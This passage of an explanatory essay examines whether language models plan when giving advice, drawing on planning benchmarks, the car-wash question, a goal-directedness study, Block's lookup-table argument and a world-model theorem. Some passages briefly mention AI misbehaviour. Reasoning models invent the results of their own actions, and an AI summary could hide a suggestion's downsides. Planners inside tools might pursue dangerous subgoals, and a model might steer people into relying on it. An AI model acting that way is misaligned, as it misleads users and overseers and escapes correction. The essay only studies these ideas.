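| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 67.5 | 58.8 | 6.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 13.1 |

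This leaderboard includes none of the leading models of October 2026, but its best score for trips still rose from 35 to 61.5 percent between January and March. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 greatly, while Alibaba's own Qwen-3.5-Plus did slightly better on trips without it.

The gap between the partial scores and the share of fully right plans does not by itself show that models struggle to combine individually correct decisions, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. If GPT-5.2's mistakes were independent, we would expect it to get about 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31 percent of trips fully right, and it got 35 percent. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 24 percent, far below its actual 61.5 percent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of the trips.

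The mistakes are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 of them at planning trips. The most common errors were failures to fit decisions together, such as activities that overlapped, days that didn't connect, or a shopping basket that didn't use the cheapest combination of coupons. There were 101 of these errors in trips and 52 in shopping. Another 86 errors in trips came from ignoring a constraint the user hadn't mentioned, such as a flight with only two tickets left for a party of four.

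### Whole plans and next steps

A model can write a whole plan in advance or choose its steps as results come in. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two approaches by testing 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 domains. In some cases, the model sees a request and a list of tools and has to write a complete plan. In others, it sees a partly finished task, including what the tools have returned so far, and chooses the next one to three actions.

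GPT-5 got 74.5 percent of whole plans right and 77.4 percent of next steps. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 64.1 and 77.3 percent, and widest among the well-known models for GPT-4o, at 19.5 and 57.6 percent. The researchers found the same pattern on 300 matched tasks. GPT-5's most common error in whole plans was breaking an instruction or constraint (16.4 percent of plans), and 6.3 percent contained a logical error. In its next steps, logical errors were more common (16.3 percent) than broken constraints (5.9 percent).

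Another language model graded these answers, and its grades are less reliable than a validator's. To see whether better grades meant better results, the researchers had three models write plans for 400 simulated tasks and revise them after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. Each model then carried out both versions. All three models did better with the revised plans in both environments. They seem to have depended on the content of their plans, unlike the networks that solved mazes after writing irrelevant searches. But in one environment, Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly worse with its own unrevised plans than with no plan.

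### Changing one fact

If a model chooses advice by its consequences, changing a fact that affects those consequences should change the advice. A question that spread online in February 2026 shows how this can fail. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the person who posted the question tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

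*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. One gives several reasons why driving such a short distance is inefficient. The other says the question is trickier than it sounds, but still recommends walking, except for people with mobility problems. Neither answer mentions that walking would leave the car behind, though both read as if the model had weighed the options.

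*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the answer "drive" is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always recommends driving would also give that answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore ask such questions in pairs. In one version the person wants to wash the car, and in the other the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and so should walk.

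Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing a word or two reverses which action people prefer, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp. Five human raters judged each version. The researchers measured how often a model chose the action that the hidden fact requires, in the version where the fact applies (p₁) and in the one where it doesn't (p₀). The difference, S = p₁ − p₀, is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for one that chooses that action equally often in both versions.

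| | Fact applies, p₁ (%) | Fact removed, p₀ (%) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.87 |

The stronger models usually changed their advice when they should have. They rarely missed a constraint, but sometimes followed one that no longer applied. Models still missed the constraint most often in questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

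The researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive". A model that understood that the car has to be there should prefer driving at every distance. Six of the seven preferred walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their curves had nearly the same shape as their curves for a trip to a coffee shop, but were shifted towards driving. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right, but its curve had the same shape too and differed only in showing a weaker preference for walking in general.

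This looks much more like weighing familiar cues than predicting what would happen to the car. But the researchers made the models answer immediately, so the result applies to answers without written reasoning. On the 100 paired questions, each model could use its default reasoning, and the stronger models did well.

The surrounding instructions can also change a model's advice. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when its instructions contained only a reasoning template called STAR. When the same template was part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. With the second version, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those clearly recommended driving,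 so a model can apparently mention the decisive fact without basing its advice on it. A program classified the answers by matching phrases and may have misread some.

Even the best of these tests covers a narrow kind of advice. Li and colleagues gave the models two options, so the models didn't have to generate their own. The details they varied concerned errands and objects rather than the asker's income, health or legal position. A comparable test for the tenant might vary whether her landlord is selling the flat or looking for a new tenant, and check whether the advice about waiting changes.

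### Missing facts and unused abilities

Sometimes the right response is to ask a question. Sun and colleagues included 100 tasks with contradictory requirements and 100 with essential information missing, all of which a model should decline. GPT-5 declined 80 of the contradictory tasks but only 40 of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72 and 19, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 65 of the tasks with missing information, the most of any model. When models didn't decline, they often made up what they needed.

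The benchmark didn't test whether models would ask the user for the missing fact instead of declining. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2023 to 2025 that found models failed to ask clarifying questions. In ordinary advice, a model can also state an assumption and carry on, which is often more helpful than refusing.

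Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied a related problem. A model may be able to gather information or compare options but not bother to do so. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. If random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

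To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. Averaging n measurements reduces the error by a factor of √n, so measuring a 10 cm block sixteen times would reduce the typical error from 1 cm to 0.25 cm. The researchers first measured how accurately the model could estimate one block's height when that was the whole task. They then simulated the towers it would build with estimates that accurate and compared them with the towers it actually built.

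All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far smaller than the likely measurement error. It wrote that it should probably measure again, then went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but didn't bring it up to the level its abilities allowed. The longer context didn't explain the drop.

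In another task, the models knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. All the models needed a prompt to recognise that their first arrangement might not be the best. Once prompted, several made full use of their abilities. So a model may be able to compare options without doing so by default. If the same is true of advice, the tenant might get the first reasonable suggestion from a model that could have found a better one.

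This study used models from before mid-2025. The researchers also tried reasoning models but had to leave them out because they often invented the results of their own actions. Another possible explanation for the lack of effort is that developers trained the models to keep answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements.

### Tracing a suggestion to its causes

None of these studies shows what happens inside a model when it gives open-ended advice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model's internal activity as it moved towards a goal on a grid. Probes found a rough map of the grid and information about several coming actions, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. As the model reasoned, its activity carried less information about the map and more about the next move. But unlike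 open-ended advice, the grid task has a definite goal and a short list of moves, and the evidence comes only from probes.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a more direct approach. They traced the word "an" back to the features that caused it, and propose doing the same for a larger action, such as making a particular suggestion. But a suggestion can be worded in many ways, so there is no single token to start from. Researchers would first need to find a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to the suggestion. As in the rhyme-steering experiments, they could take the difference between the average activity before the model recommends a formal letter and the average before it recommends suing. If changing the activity along this direction changes the advice, they could then trace which features contributed to activity in that direction.

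Hanna and Ameisen say that little past work has traced such high-level actions, and nobody seems to have published a trace for practical advice. The experiments that steered short answers come closest, but they examined only the effects of the chosen answer, not why the model chose it. Tracing is also limited because few large open models have the second network it requires.

The car wash question might be a good place to start, because the answer is one word and walking obviously leaves the car at home. Researchers could take an open model that answers "drive" when the user wants to wash the car and "walk" when the user wants a gift card, and trace both answers. They could then look for a feature representing the car being left at home, and test whether suppressing it changes the first answer to "walk". If they found only features for short distances and for car washes in general, that would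 fit a model that weighs cues rather than planning, although their tools might have missed the feature.

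## What a good answer shows about how it was made

The case that language models plan when they advise people still rests mostly on the advice itself. The argument has three premises: good advice names actions that lead to the goal, finding such actions in a new situation requires evaluating actions by their consequences, and current systems give good advice in new situations. Each premise is true on some reading, but the conclusion that current systems plan follows only from stronger readings of the second and third, which no one has established.

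### Results and approval

A solicitor who reads a model's advice to the tenant can judge it only by whether she would have given the same advice, because she can't see whether it will get the tenant's deposit back. Most tests of open-ended advice use the same standard. Sun and colleagues had a language model grade plans, and Li and colleagues compared models' choices with those of human raters. Developers also train models partly on answers that people rate highly.

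To produce advice that experts approve of, a model needs information about experts but may have much less about landlords. If "good" means "approved by experts", the second premise is false, because a model could produce good answers by imitating answers that get high marks.

In familiar situations, expert approval and good results usually go together, since experts approve of what they have seen work. Sun and colleagues also found some agreement between the two, as models got better results with plans they had revised after criticism. But people can approve of bad advice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions the worry that an AI's summary of its suggestion might leave out an important downside or present the suggestion in the most attractive way. Experts can also be unable to recognise good advice. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky imagines an adviser that names a DNA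 sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Approval and results are most likely to differ in new situations, which the second and third premises are about, because experts have no past cases to go by.

Results are an imperfect measure of advice. A letter with a 74 percent chance of recovering the tenant's money will fail about one time in four, though it may still have been her best option. Advice can also meet the stated goal without giving the person what they want. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine truthfully answers that the disease will soon be fatal, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

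The first premise therefore needs a small correction. Good advice names an action whose chance of bringing about what the asker wants is high compared with the alternatives. This makes the third premise harder to establish, because nobody can measure that chance in ordinary life.

### Answers that someone worked out earlier

The best-known counterexample to the second premise is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is also finite, though enormous. Block imagines programmers listing every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks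 one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it picks again from the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

If the programmers included a housing lawyer, this machine could advise the tenant and answer her follow-up questions as well as the lawyer could, but it would never work anything out. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits its programmers, because if the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

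The machine doesn't evaluate consequences, so it is a counterexample to the second premise if that premise is about the system that gives the answer. To write a sensible reply, though, the programmers would have had to consider what a landlord might do. They would have done this before the tenant asked her question, whereas a person answering over a two-way radio would do it after hearing her.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers a case with about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But logical possibility isn't enough to challenge a premise about systems that people actually build.

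A cookbook does exist, though, and it contains sound advice without computing anything. Its author, or some earlier cook, may have learned that onions added too late stay hard by tasting the soup rather than by predicting the result. The second premise therefore has to count observing consequences as a way of evaluating them.

A trained network is harder to classify. DeepMind's chess network relies on Stockfish's earlier evaluations, but it also plays well in positions outside its training data, whereas a cookbook is no help with a dish it doesn't contain. Block accepts that a machine could have an intelligence of its own if people gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. A network could fall anywhere between his stored conversations and a machine like that, depending on what it learned.

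Block also notes that a list like his could arise by chance, without any programmers, in which case nobody would have evaluated anything. But if one action in twenty works, a list filled in at random gets 100 questions right with probability 20⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, so this exception has no practical importance.

The programmers, the cook and Stockfish all evaluated consequences before anyone asked for advice. The second premise holds if it means only that, apart from luck, good advice depends on someone or something having evaluated consequences at some time. A model's good advice then shows that someone or something planned or tested, possibly the people who wrote the training text. To conclude that the model planned, one would also have to show that those earlier evaluations weren't enough to produce the answer.

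*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's account of his own example, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not that of its internal processes. Block considers whether asking the machine about the latest news might expose it, and replies that an intelligent person can be ignorant of the news too. For an adviser, the better test is to supply the news. If the tenant explains that the law on deposits changed last month, a person can work out what follows, while a table completed last year has a useful answer only if the programmers anticipated the change.

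### Why a world model is not yet planning

A theorem from Google DeepMind seems to support a stronger version of the second premise. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any system competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each next situation is, given the current situation and the action taken.

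The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The system always knows which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from. The probabilities never change. The system receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. It must also be competent, which means that for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, researchers can then recover an estimate p̂ from the system's choices alone, with

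|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the system bets. Suppose knocking on a door opens it 30 percent of the time. Researchers ask a robot to knock 20 times and make one of two things happen: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. They repeat this for different values of r. "More than r" is the better bet until r reaches 6, where the chance of "at most r" first passes one half, so a perfect robot switches there. Researchers can then estimate the door's probability as 6/20, or 30 percent. A less competent robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

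With p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 1 percent, such as a landlord going bankrupt, the error can be up to about 0.015, so a system could treat the event as impossible and still be within the theorem's limit. Richens and colleagues point out that competent systems don't have to learn rare events.

They also prove that this does not hold for a system that is only good at achieving immediate results. Such a system only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require estimating how likely it is to work. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from systems that failed completely at some goals, as long as the systems did well on average.

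Language models that give advice don't meet these assumptions, because they never see the tenant's whole situation and usually pick their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions. When the system can choose at random, however, it must achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, and the estimates are less accurate. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers systems that see only part of their environment, but only if researchers can reset it and start again, which isn't possible in a dispute with a landlord.

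Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the system plans. The theorem holds whatever the system's design, so it also covers a version of Block's table that stores a good action for every goal and every history. Researchers could question this table and calculate that the door opens 30 percent of the time, although the table never uses that number to choose an action. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model is encoded in the system's choices, not that the system uses it to plan. A system can also have a world model without choosing anything, as a weather forecasting program does.

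The theorem shows that broad competence at multi-step goals requires information about consequences. A language model could have learned that information from finished advice in its training data. It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to language models as advisers, because nobody has shown that they have such broad competence in a world where laws and landlords change.

### How new is a new question?

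The third premise is now well supported in classical planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' new tasks even with random names. It is weaker for ordinary advice because it is hard to show that a question is new. Outsiders can't search the training text of the leading models. Even if they could, they would mainly find matching words, and a question worded in a new way can still have a standard answer.

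Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model looks up every answer in a stored table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on an AI discussion forum, observes that such a table grows with the number of questions it covers, while a program that computes the answers stays the same length. If N questions and N answers are all different, even the most compressed table needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, enough for a table of at most about 23 billion questions. Researchers can't ask that many, but they can test a random sample. Twenty blocks can be arranged in more than 3 × 10²⁰ ways. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 problems with randomly chosen starting arrangements, it can almost certainly solve far more than 23 billion, so it can't be reading all the answers from a table.

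This leaves many kinds of retrieval possible. The comments on the post describe a program that squares the last digit of a number by finding the digit and looking up its square in a table. It can handle an unlimited number of inputs with about ten stored answers. A language model might similarly reduce the tenant's story to "landlord withholding deposit" and retrieve the usual advice. It could respond sensibly to any number of differently worded stories without considering what would happen in any of them.

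A better idea of novelty comes from *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, which says that matching situations to known responses fails when the best response can't be interpolated from them. One could therefore measure how new a question is by how badly borrowed advice would do:

novelty = P(a\*) − P(a₀)

Here a\* is the best available action, a₀ is the advice that suits the most similar question in the training text, and P is the chance of success in the new situation. Rewording a question leaves its novelty at zero. Suppose tenants with a contract like hers usually do best to wait until the landlord finds a new tenant. Her landlord is selling the flat, so waiting has no chance of success. If a letter is the best option and works with the invented probability used earlier, 0.74, the novelty is 0.74, even though her question differs from a familiar one by only one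 fact.

This measure requires publicly available training text, a way to decide which questions are similar, and known chances of success. Researchers could have all three for Blocksworld, or for trips planned from a fixed database. For real advice they would need a rougher method, such as comparing a model with a program that finds the closest human-written answer and changes only the names and amounts. If the model's advice worked no better than the program's on questions about a law passed after the model was trained, the model's success would be poor evidence of planning. The paired questions from Li and colleagues come closest to such a test, but they offered only two options.

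### What each explanation predicts

A good answer has three main possible explanations. The model may have retrieved a plan and adapted it. It may rely on planning done in training, when someone or something compared outcomes and the network learned a rule or score that extends the results to new cases. Or it may plan while answering, by working out, inside the network or in writing, what the possible actions would lead to in this case.

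| Test | Retrieval | Planning done in training | Planning while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation: new names, same structure | Success falls sharply | Success falls if the learned rule depends on the names | Success falls little, if the model can use the stated rules |
| Changed goal, same situation | Advice suits the usual goal | Advice suits goals like those in training | Advice also suits unusual goals |
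| Longer problems | Success falls beyond the length of familiar plans | Success lasts while a learned routine applies | Success falls as the alternatives multiply |
| More thinking time | Little gain | Gain mainly from carrying out routine steps | Largest gain where there are most alternatives to compare |
| Changing the represented outcome of one action | Advice stays the same | Advice stays the same unless the change also alters a stored score | Advice switches when another action now looks better |

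None of the first four tests is decisive. A planner whose knowledge is tied to familiar words will fail under obfuscation, and extra writing can help even when it is irrelevant, as it did in the shuffled-maze experiment. Small mistakes add up in long plans whatever the method, so a better test keeps the length fixed and increases the number of choices.

Changing the goal is an easy test to run, and it is hard for a model to pass by retrieving an existing answer. The tenant might want a good reference from her landlord more than she wants the money, in which case the usual advice to send a letter threatening court would be bad. Or she might want the money, but not before April. The more unusual the goal, the less likely anyone has already written down the answer. The theorem's proof also depends on the idea that one habitual response can't serve many different goals in the same environment.

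The last test is the most direct. Researchers would find where the network represents the landlord's likely reaction to a letter, change it from "pays" to "ignores it", and see whether the model then recommends suing. If the network holds only a finished score for each action, this change would not affect the advice, though changing the score would. Cruz's experiment on chess puzzles with two good lines of play is the closest anyone has come to this test.

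One answer can also combine all three processes. A model might retrieve "write a letter" and "go to court" as options, dismiss a third because of a rule it learned in training, and use its written reasoning to compare the remaining two.

### Planning for someone else's goal

Even if the tests showed that a model plans while it answers, it wouldn't follow that the model has a goal of its own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky, who thought it a category error to say that a tool "wants" something when it only calculates the best action and reports it. The theorem's setup also separates planning from having a goal. The system receives the goal as an input, like the history so far, and applies whatever it knows to any goal it receives. The same model could plan just as well for the landlord if he asked how to keep the deposit.

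Evidence that the model had its own goal would have to be a pattern that persists across different people and requests. For example, its recommendations might keep leading people to rely on it more, whether they asked about deposits or soup, even when other advice would have served them better. No single answer could show such a pattern, however much planning went into it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is less reassuring than Karnofsky. It warns that a planner inside a tool might discover dangerous subgoals and pursue them while working out its answer, which is a reason to worry about planning even when the user supplies the goal. But a subgoal that the model adopts only to answer the tenant's question depends on her goal, and would lapse once the model stopped working on the question. The essay also points out that advice can have large unintended effects. For example, drivers who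 follow Google Maps change the traffic. A program that sends thousands of them down the same side street can cause a jam there, even though its only task was to find each driver a fast route.
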